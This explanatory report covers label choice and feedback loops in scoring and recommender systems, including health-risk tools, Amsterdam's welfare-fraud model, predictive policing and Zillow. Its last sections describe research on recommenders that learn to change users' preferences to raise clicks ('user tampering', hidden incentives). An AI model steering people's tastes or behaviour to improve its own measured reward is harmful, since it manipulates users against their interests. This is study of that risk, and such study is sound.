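*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to roughly 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained the tool's inputs and scores, along with later patient outcomes, for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients who received primary care at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

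The tool did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical spending from the previous year's insurance claims. At the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

A common check on such a tool is calibration, which requires people with the same score R to have the same average outcome Y whatever their group:

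E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, because they generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Every patient in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations for the spending gap, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

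To estimate how many patients the gap affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation relied on how ill each patient turned out to be, which no hospital knows in advance.

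In a more realistic test, the researchers trained new models on the same data with different labels. They held back a third of the data from training, and the table describes the 3% of patients in that third whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
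| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it ranked as highest-risk, while the share of total costs those patients accounted for fell by 4.4 percentage points. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, close to the 18.3% expected from a random draw at each level of the score.

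The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed only the model's label, to an index of cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In the invented example, an index that weights conditions and cost equally, with $2,000 counted as one condition, gives Anna 4 and Beth 3.5. Beth's score is now closer to Anna's, but the cost part of the index still keeps it lower.

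The experiment is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity. However, the 84% is not a measured change in who received care, because the experiment used past records and, when the paper appeared, the manufacturer only planned to include the improvements in a future version. Neither label measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. Health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most.

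### Labels that past decisions have changed

Developers of newer health tools still have to choose a label, and some now ask a language model to help. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) studied a problem that arises even when the label measures the right thing. To identify who needs help, a hospital has to predict what would happen to each patient without it. But some patients in its records received help and did better as a result, so similar patients look low-risk.

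Imagine 100 past patients with identical files, half of whom joined a care programme. Of those who joined, 10% later had an emergency admission, compared with 40% of the others. A model trained on all 100 predicts a risk of 25%. If the hospital offers the programme only to people with a predicted risk above 30%, it will refuse the next patient with the same file, even though that patient's risk without the programme is 40%.

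The remedy is to train only on patients who did not join. In Zhang and Coston's notation, X is the file, Y the recorded outcome, T is 1 for people who received help and 0 for others, and Y(0) is what would have happened without help:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The two sides are equal if the file contains everything relevant that influenced the original choice, and if, for every kind of file, some patients went without help. If doctors had enrolled people who looked frail in ways nobody recorded, the remaining patients would be healthier than average and the 40% would be too low.

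Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for risk models in health care, child welfare and employment. Without a hint in the prompt, none of the six models tested in August 2026 dealt with the problem in health care or child welfare. The five newer models, tested in September, did so in 2% of their health care responses and 23% of their child welfare responses. In 57% of their child welfare responses, the newer models included an explanation that past decisions had affected the outcomes but did not correct for this in the code.

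When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the method, 99–100% of responses used a suitable procedure. The newer models nearly always did so when given only a description of the intervention and the intended use. But an analyst who does not know about the problem is unlikely to ask for one. Analysts may also defer to the AI on the choice of label. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

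### Jobs people want and jobs they can get

A job recommender could plausibly predict at least two things, which jobs a person would like and which they could get. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, argue that neither is enough on its own. In their model, the value of recommending a vacancy rises with both how much the job seeker would gain from the job and how likely an application is to succeed. An application shows that the person thought applying was worth the effort, but not how much they stood to gain from the job.

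Let a be the probability that the person applies and p the probability that an employer hires them if they do. Under the researchers' assumption about how tastes vary, the value of recommending a vacancy is proportional to

p × [−ln(1 − a)]

The second factor grows faster than a, because a vacancy that nearly everyone applies for tends to be worth much more than the effort of applying. Three invented vacancies show how the rankings can differ:

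| Vacancy | Chance of applying (a) | Chance of success (p) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular but competitive | 30% | 2% | 0.0071 |
| Fairly attractive and attainable | 10% | 10% | 0.0105 |
| Easy to get but unappealing | 1% | 30% | 0.0030 |

A system that predicts applications ranks the competitive job first, and one that predicts success ranks the unappealing job first. Both rank the vacancy with the highest value second.

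Bied and colleagues tested such rankings with France's public employment service in two randomised experiments in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region. They emailed 102,314 job seekers in March 2022, of whom 18,947 took part, and 150,000 in June 2023, of whom 30,973 took part. Each participant saw ten vacancies chosen by a randomly assigned algorithm.

The first experiment compared a neural network trained on past hires with a ranking of vacancies by job seekers' stated search criteria. Occupation and skills made up about two thirds of the criteria score, and location, wage, hours and qualifications made up most of the rest. On average, the neural network's top vacancy came 2,027th in the ranking by search criteria. Three mixtures of the two methods first kept the vacancies with the best hiring prospects and then ordered them by the search criteria.

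Participants gave their lowest ratings to the vacancies that best matched their own criteria. They gave their highest ratings to a mixture that kept only the half with better hiring prospects, and they clicked on 15% more of its vacancies than of those chosen by criteria alone (about 4.8% against 4.2%). Stated criteria are therefore also a proxy, and the employment service had set their weights. The experiment led to only three recorded hires, too few to compare.

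In the second experiment, the researchers added one model that predicted applications and another that combined hiring, stated preferences and predicted applications. Participants applied for about twice as many of the jobs these models recommended as of those recommended using search criteria. Hires remained rare, at 0.42 per thousand recommendations based on search criteria. One mixture had about three times that rate, but the evidence for a difference was weak, and no other algorithm's rate was reliably different.

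The researchers also used their formula to estimate the value of each recommendation. The combined model came close to the best possible ranking, and the model that predicted only applications was not far behind. The theoretically wrong target therefore did little harm in this setting, although Bied and colleagues warn that it could do more where recommendations have a stronger effect on applications. The value estimates depend on the assumptions behind the formula. Neither experiment had a control group without recommendations, so they compare designs but cannot show that any of them helped people find work. The model also does not account for competition between job seekers who receive the same recommendation.

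### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing a welfare-fraud model in 2019, the year a scandal broke over a national algorithm. That algorithm had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The city's model, Smart Check, would screen welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites a city adviser who said that more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

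Amsterdam's welfare fraud model learned from the label "investigation-worthy", which came from about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. If staff had judged one group more harshly, the model would have learned the same bias. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

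The city tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts rechecked the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports also obtained figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which give different answers depending on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
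|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Amsterdam chose to equalise wrongful flags as a share of all applicants, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Yet a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong than a flag on a non-Dutch applicant. The measures conflict because staff judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. All three measures of wrongful flags depend on that judgement, so they could not be used to tell whether the difference came from the applications or from the staff who assessed them.

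To reduce the gap, the city reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants labeled "investigation-worthy" and more to Western applicants with that label, and did the reverse for applicants without it. This removed most of the difference in wrongful flags by nationality, but the gap between full-time parents and others grew.

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. The model led to more investigations than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Pulitzer Center reported that the project team could not rule out discrimination but wanted about another year to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped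 the pilot that November. By then the model had cost an estimated €500,000 at least. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists it as out of use but still includes the claim that it can assess applications better than a staff member.

The failure probably had causes other than the subjective label. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that this made the threshold for a flag too low, which the city could have corrected. Lighthouse found no clear reason for the reversed bias. The city ran Lighthouse's tests on its own data and returned only totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

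### Better labels, several labels or no score

Changing the label worked well on the health tool's past data because hospitals already recorded illness as well as cost. The new label was still imperfect, because a chronic condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it. Beth, who misses appointments, may have a fifth condition that nobody has diagnosed. If so, a label based on diagnoses would still understate her needs, though by less than a label based on cost.

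Fraud is hard to record because it depends on what the claimant intended. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used inaccurate claims as its model's label, which combined deliberate fraud with honest mistakes. Independent investigations later found that the model's errors differed systematically by age, disability and other characteristics. Employers have a similar problem. They cannot easily measure who would have succeeded in a job, so they may use their own past hiring decisions instead. Amazon's recruiting algorithm penalised applications from women's colleges.

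When every available label is flawed, developers can use several, as the French model did when it combined signals about hiring, preferences and applications. Coston proposes using several labels to check a finished model. The developer lists outcomes that are reasonable stand-ins for the real target, such as grades and later employment for a university admissions model, and one that the model should not be predicting, such as race. After adjusting the score to each outcome, the developer compares the average prediction errors. The model passes only if the data show with high confidence that its error is larger for the forbidden outcome than for every acceptable one.

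In Coston's admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Failing is inconclusive because the test can miss a real difference. Passing is also limited evidence, since a health tool could predict costs much better than it predicts race and still give Black patients scores that are too low for their illness. Adding more acceptable outcomes would not expose that error if they all depend on access to care.

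The remaining option is to use no score. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, called for the city to drop Smart Check in March 2022, before the live pilot. It argued that using an algorithm on all applicants was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Amnesty International and other campaigners oppose any use of AI by public bodies for such decisions. Zhang and Coston cite a more moderate position, that developers must justify predictions about people before an organisation acts on them. Smart Check failed that test by the city's own criteria, since it neither reduced investigations nor made them more accurate.

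When an agency drops a score, the judgements that produced its label remain. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that the city had returned to a biased process without confronting that bias. The caseworkers' bias is a good reason to test them as carefully as software, but it does not justify using a model that performs no better than they do.

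Some critics would rather change what the city looks for. Hilde Weerts, in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find residents entitled to assistance who have not applied. That tool would also make mistakes, but a resident it wrongly selected would get an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation.

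## Systems that learn from data they helped create

Amsterdam trained its welfare-fraud model on cases that caseworkers had chosen to investigate. If the city had kept the model and retrained it a few years later, the model would have selected many of the new training cases. This would have been a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. The system produces an output, such as a risk score or a list of videos, somebody responds to it, and engineers retrain the model on the logged result.

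A system's output can affect the logged data by determining which outcomes people observe. For example, investigators find fraud only among the people they investigate. An output can also change the outcome itself. A high risk score may lead a lender to charge more interest, leaving the borrower unable to keep up with the payments.

### A patrol that follows its own records

Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal crime, but the police have recorded 55 incidents in North and 45 in South. Every day, software sends the only patrol to the district with more records. Wherever the patrol goes, it discovers one incident every two days. It goes to North every day, because North starts with more records and South's count never grows. After 100 days the records stand at 105 and 45, and North's share has risen from 55% to 70%. After 1,000 days it is 92.5%. Although every record from North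 is accurate, retraining the software on more of them increases the error.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed a less extreme rule, under which the patrol visits each district with a probability equal to its share of the records. They modelled this as drawing balls from an urn, where the colour of each ball determines which district the patrol visits. If the patrol discovers a crime there, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Otherwise, it goes back alone.

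With equal crime rates, North's share of the balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting numbers. If North starts with 55 balls and the other district with 45, North's final share averages 55% and usually lies between 45% and 65%. The police never learn that the crime rates are equal, although neither district's share grows toward 100%.

In the urn model, if the crime rates differ at all, the district with the higher rate eventually receives nearly all the patrols. Say a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% of the time in district B. B should receive 52.4% of the patrols, but its share tends to 100% because B gains more records per visit and those records bring it more visits. This is the limit over an infinitely long run, and the gap can open very slowly. On average, A's record count grows in proportion to B's raised to the power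 10/11, so if both start with 50 records, B typically needs about 100,000 before it has twice as many as A.

The loop ran much faster in a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California. The rates in the two busiest districts were further apart, at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and each record had a 1% chance each day of disappearing. Within 1,000 simulated days, the urn model was sending all patrols to the district with 56.7% of the two districts' drug use.

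Crime reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they also come from places that officers don't visit. If reports and discoveries count equally in the 10% and 11% example, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives B a share of 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. This result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, but Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting differs by area and type of crime.

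Their correction is to discard some of the discovered incidents. The more likely the patrol was to visit a district, the more of that district's incidents the police leave out of the training data. If the patrol visits A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, the police keep an incident from A with probability 1 − p and one from B with probability p. The chance of adding a record on a given day is then

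for A: p × (crime rate in A) × (1 − p)

for B: (1 − p) × (crime rate in B) × p

Both lines contain the factors p and 1 − p, so new records arrive in proportion to the crime rates. Suppose a patrol spends 90 days in North and 10 in South, and again finds an incident every two days in each district. It discovers 45 incidents in North and 5 in South. Keeping 10% of the North incidents and 90% of the South incidents leaves an average of 4.5 for each district.

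The correction fails if p is 0 or 1, because both products are then zero. In the original example, the patrol never visits South, so the police would discard every incident from North and the records would stay at 55 and 45. Reweighting cannot replace missing observations, so some patrols have to go to each district, even if only to collect data. The correction also assumes that officers discover crime equally well everywhere. If they record twice as much of the same behaviour in one district, the filtered data will still show twice as much crime there.

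Ensign and colleagues also applied the filter to PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction program that the Los Angeles police and other forces have used. In year-long simulations, PredPol's unfiltered predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right ratio. With the filter, the predictions fluctuated around that ratio.

### When predictions change the outcome

The patrol software changes what the police see but, in the example, has no effect on crime. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies "performative" predictions, which influence the outcome they are meant to predict.

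Ordinary machine learning looks for parameters θ that minimise a loss ℓ, a measure of prediction error, on data from a fixed distribution. If the deployed model affects the data, the distribution depends on θ as well. Perdomo and colleagues write it as D(θ) and define the performative risk as the expected loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

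An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_stable)

An invented loan version of one of their examples shows how the two can differ. Half of a lender's customers are high-risk and half are low-risk. If everyone paid the same interest, 70% of the high-risk group and 30% of the low-risk group would miss a payment. But the lender charges more interest when it predicts more risk. For each percentage point a prediction is above 50%, the true rate of missed payments rises by a quarter of a point, and for each point below 50%, it falls by the same amount.

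The first model predicts that 70% of the high-risk group will miss a payment, and 75% do. The retrained model predicts 75%, and 76.25% miss a payment. After a few more rounds of retraining, the predicted and actual rates are both 76.7%.

| Model | Prediction for high-risk group | Share who miss a payment | Mean squared error, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
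| Optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups, which leads to interest rates that make the groups easier to tell apart. Its error is therefore lower, even though its predictions are wrong by ten points. The model is optimal only in the sense that it minimizes prediction error. Under it, ten more of every hundred high-risk customers miss a payment than if everybody paid the same interest rate.

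Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by a given amount. The loss must have curvature of at least γ (strong convexity), and its gradient must not change faster than β as the parameters or the data change (smoothness). Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the loan example, a quarter of the distance remains after each round.

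If the data respond too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts a traffic jam there and crowd onto it whenever the app predicts none. A model that always predicts the last outcome will alternate between the two forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining is no longer guaranteed to settle if any one of the three assumptions fails. A neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its parameters, and *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending on the network's predictions rather than its parameters.

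Retraining can converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond only weakly to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β, so retraining converges, and the stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. An operator who checked only whether the model had stopped changing would accept it. Operators also rarely know D(θ), so they can't check the condition on ε in advance.

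### The bedtime campaign

The sleep reminders on the Chinese short-video platform show how a recommender may learn from its operator's own intervention. The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users whose feeds boosted the celebrities' reminders with 100,000 whose feeds did not. A reminder appeared in the feeds of 18.48% of users with the boost and 2.26% of those without it. The boost directly changed at most one video in each user's feed, out of roughly 400 a day.

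| Outcome | Campaign week | Following eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +6.9% in the first week, falling to +3.6% in the eighth |
| Total use | +2.18% | +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no clear effect |
| Live-stream viewing | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The percentages cover everyone assigned to the boost, including the large majority who never received a reminder. For users who received one because of the boost, Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 92.85%. This figure overstates the change in those users' habits, because it compares them with an average that includes people who were asleep. About a third of the sample never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week, and the boost had no measurable effect on them. There is weak evidence that late-night use fell by about 2% among people who had not used the app at night in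 the week before the campaign, so the reminders may have worked as intended on a few of them.

Luo and colleagues call their explanation "forced exploration". If the recommender underestimates a user's interest in celebrities, it shows few celebrity videos and so receives few reactions that could correct the estimate. In their model, the platform updates its policy only when the estimate moves far enough to make an update worthwhile. Suppose a user's true interest is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate is 0.3, and the platform ignores changes of 0.1 or less. A week of ordinary data that closes a fifth of the gap moves the estimate by only 0.06, so the feed stays the same. If the campaign's data close half the gap, the estimate moves by 0.15 and the platform changes the feed.

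The lasting effect fits this account, since the boost was no longer active in the later weeks. The rest of the feed also changed. During the campaign, the share of recommendations devoted to games rose by 3.85% and to anime by 2.19%, while the share for books fell by 2.42%. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in users' feeds before the campaign tended to gain the most. However, celebrity entertainment rose by only 1.46%, and by 0.58% in the following weeks, which is surprisingly little if the recommender had detected unmet demand for celebrities.

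A simpler explanation is that the celebrities persuaded or amused people, but then the effect should have faded quickly and stayed close to the reminders. The clips could also have advertised celebrity content, in which case viewing should have risen more in categories related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues measured how often users watched the videos they were served. The rate rose in almost every category, with no clear tendency to rise more in the celebrity-related ones. The clips may instead have made people fonder of the platform in general. Live-stream viewing did not rise, which counts against this, but Luo and colleagues cannot rule it out.

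Habit is harder to rule out as an explanation. Someone who stays up late for a week may keep doing so, and if people watch more gaming videos and fewer book videos at 3 a.m., the mix would change even if the recommender never corrected its estimates. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat old viewing patterns rather than reshape the feed across 38 categories, but a new habit of watching at night could do both. They also expected the largest changes among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

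The experiment randomised the boost but not the retraining. A decisive test would have kept the campaign's data out of the model for a random half of the boosted users. If late-night use had returned to normal in that half but stayed high in the other, the recommender's learning would have been the cause of the lasting increase.

### Why short tests miss these effects

A one-week test would have shown that the reminders were backfiring, because the effect was largest at the start. But it would have missed most of the harm, since roughly three quarters of the extra late-night use over the nine weeks came after the campaign.

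When all users share one model, a small test of a new feature measures how people respond before the recommender has adapted to it. If 1% of users receive the feature, the other 99% still supply nearly all the training data, so the model hardly changes. After a full launch, every user's data reflect the feature, and the model may change a great deal.

The two groups in a test can also influence each other through the shared data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this "symbiosis bias". For example, a new algorithm might show its users more recently published videos. The old algorithm then learns from their reactions which of these videos are good and recommends those to the comparison group. Because the comparison group also benefits, the new algorithm looks less useful than it is.

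Brennan and colleagues looked for this bias in an experiment on a large recommender that boosted recent videos in some countries and not in others. Among the countries without the boost, those whose viewing overlapped more with the boosted countries also watched more of the recent videos. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation between countries is not rigorous proof. In their simulations, the bias varied with the algorithms, and in the worst cases the test overstated how often users accepted recommendations by a factor of nearly ten. At the short-video platform, the same sharing would have raised use in the comparison group too, so Luo and colleagues regard their estimates as lower bounds.

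One remedy is to train each algorithm only on data from its own users. That removes the sharing, but each algorithm then has less data and may perform worse than it would after launch. Brennan and colleagues also simulated two other designs, one that divides the videos as well as the users and one that assigns whole clusters of similar users to one algorithm. The cluster design avoids the shortage of data, but it removed less of the bias and gave less precise results. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) adds that completely isolating the two groups is often infeasible. With any of these designs, the test is still too short to capture effects that take months, such as lasting changes in users' attitudes.

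### Errors that grow and errors that fade

Whether retraining entrenches an error depends partly on how much of the error each round passes on. Researchers often divide feedback loops into reinforcing ones, which amplify a change, and balancing ones, which dampen it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that it is more useful to ask where the system ends up. The loan example, for instance, is a reinforcing loop, but it settles after a few rounds.

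The most complete measurement of a feedback loop in a deployed system comes from a study of the property website Zillow. Its Zestimate algorithm values 104 million American homes, partly from the prices of similar homes, and sellers and buyers look at the valuations when they set prices. Zillow changed the algorithm three times in 2019, which moved many valuations suddenly for reasons unrelated to the individual homes. In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) used these jumps in data from Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh to estimate that a 1% higher valuation raises the asking price by 0.733%. For a given asking price, it raises the sale price by a further 0.081%.

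An error in a home's valuation shrinks with each round of the feedback loop, because each response is smaller than the change that caused it. Even if 73.3% of the error carried over each round, a 10% overvaluation would fall to about 2% after five rounds. Zillow also averages over several comparable homes, so high and low errors can cancel out. Fu and colleagues checked their simulations against the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which pushed prices up in some postal areas and down in others, and found that the gaps disappeared within months.

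This is good evidence about one-off errors, but a bias that the algorithm added again in every round would not fade. If each round passed on 73.3% of the accumulated error, the total bias would level off at nearly four times the amount added each round.

These systems also differ in whether later data reveal their errors. If Zillow overvalues a house, a buyer can inspect it and refuse to pay that much, and the sale price then enters Zillow's data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital where this correction is missing. Doctors there offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted chance of survival of at least 10%. A model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they do not receive ECMO and they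 die. The next version of the model learns from those deaths and predicts 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's data will not reflect the improvement, because none of them receive it.

Retraining can damage a model that works. In a hypothetical example from Balcarcel and colleagues, doctors respond to a warning of dangerously low blood pressure and keep the pressure from falling, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the log. A model retrained on such cases, like one trained on patients whom a care programme has already helped, rates people who need treatment as low-risk. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend making predictions that account for treatment and randomly assigning hospitals or teams to use a model or not, although such trials can be slow, expensive or unethical.

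There is no reliable figure for how often deployed systems entrench their own errors, and most of the evidence for the problem comes from simulations. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), each simulated user's consumption became less varied over time with every recommender tested, as long as users followed recommendations at a fixed rate. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that purchases generally became concentrated on fewer products, but users became more alike only under some recommenders. It describes the existing evidence as sparse and often contradictory. Both papers note that outside researchers can rarely observe real platforms for long enough to study these effects.

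Many people have warned about feedback loops in predictive policing, but there is little field evidence. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found feedback loops when it simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, but with all crime records included, patrols became concentrated mostly in White neighbourhoods. Bias grew faster with PredPol than with conventional maps of crime hot spots, though PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average.

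In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed arrest data from the main field test, a randomised trial of predictive policing in Los Angeles. According to a Police1 news article, *Study*, predictive policing did not lead to racially biased arrests. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the PredPol model, but randomisation limits how much that could affect the result. The finding counts against the claim that such software inevitably increases racial bias. It does not show whether the records drifted away from actual crime, because arrests also depend on where officers go.

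Some systems are never retrained on the data they helped create. The systematic review *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* found that hospitals often put models into use without a plan for updating them. A model that nobody retrains can still harm patients by influencing their treatment, but it does not become more extreme by learning from the results.

The field results from Zillow and Los Angeles are therefore more reassuring than the simulations, but they come from only two systems. Zillow can check its estimates against home sales, while many scoring tools have no comparable check. Lenders have no repayment records for applicants they refused, and police forces have few records from districts they do not patrol. Errors are most likely to become entrenched in such systems, where they are also hardest to detect from ordinary logs.

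## How recommenders change their users

A recommender can raise its score by predicting users more accurately, or by changing them so that they become easier to predict or engage. A feed can influence its users' tastes, much as Zillow's valuations influenced the house prices they were estimating. If the reward counts only clicks, the recommender gets the same reward whether or not the feed created the taste that led to a click.

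Suppose a user clicks on 40% of cooking videos and 30% of political ones. Each political video raises the chance of a click on the next one by five percentage points, up to a maximum of 75%, while the user's interest in cooking stays the same. Over ten recommendations, the expected numbers of clicks are

cooking: 10 × 0.40 = 4.0

politics: 0.30 + 0.35 + … + 0.75 = 5.25

A system that considers only the next click always recommends cooking. One that maximises total clicks recommends politics from the start, even though the user initially prefers cooking. Its designers only had to reward clicks over a long enough period (here, more than five recommendations) for changing the user's preference to increase the total. They need not have intended this outcome or even thought about politics.

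### Incentives that short-sighted training hides

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes that an algorithm causes in the data it receives. A feed can change individual users' interests or change who uses it. A news service that publishes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. If the people who stay are easier to predict, the recommender becomes more accurate without learning anything new about anyone.

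A recommender has an incentive to change its users whenever the change would improve its measured performance. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive hidden if the learning method would not find it, however long training lasted. For example, a system that learns from one click at a time does not learn how today's recommendation affects next month's audience. Designers may unknowingly rely on the incentive staying hidden, then expose it when they change the training method.

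To test this, the researchers had an agent play a game against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did in the last round and what it does now:

| Last round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. With the discount factor γ set to 0, the agent should ignore the next round and defect. If it cooperates, it has learned to give up reward now to improve its future situation. In a feed, this would be harmful, because the equivalent of cooperating would be showing people something they don't want now because it makes them more profitable later.

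With a standard learning method, the agents defected as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of an agent at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward and discount factor hadn't changed, because agents that happened to cooperate earned higher rewards and were copied. Q-learning, another common method, failed in three of five runs even without this selection, with agents cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last move can credit the current move with the effect of the previous one. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that a system ignores the future.

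Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users with little interest in the top article became less likely to return. They trained a simple neural network to predict clicks, with and without population-based training. With population-based training, the predictions improved sooner, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left.

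The researchers had built some shift into the simulation, so they tested whether the training method would increase it. It did, but only among systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, and only when users left faster than their interests changed. As a remedy, the researchers tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would receive the benefit of any influence it had. This worked in the small tests but failed in the news simulation.

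Platforms also test many versions of a recommender and tend to keep those that retain the most users, which resembles the selection step in population-based training. In principle, this could favour versions that change users, even if each version predicts only the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not study real platforms, so their work does not show how strong this effect is.

### A recommender that polarises simulated users

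Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders designed to plan ahead. They say a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. Every recommender influences people to some extent, but this definition covers only those whose behaviour depends on that influence. In the cooking example, the system that plans ahead would recommend cooking if political videos did not change the user, so its choice of politics is tampering.

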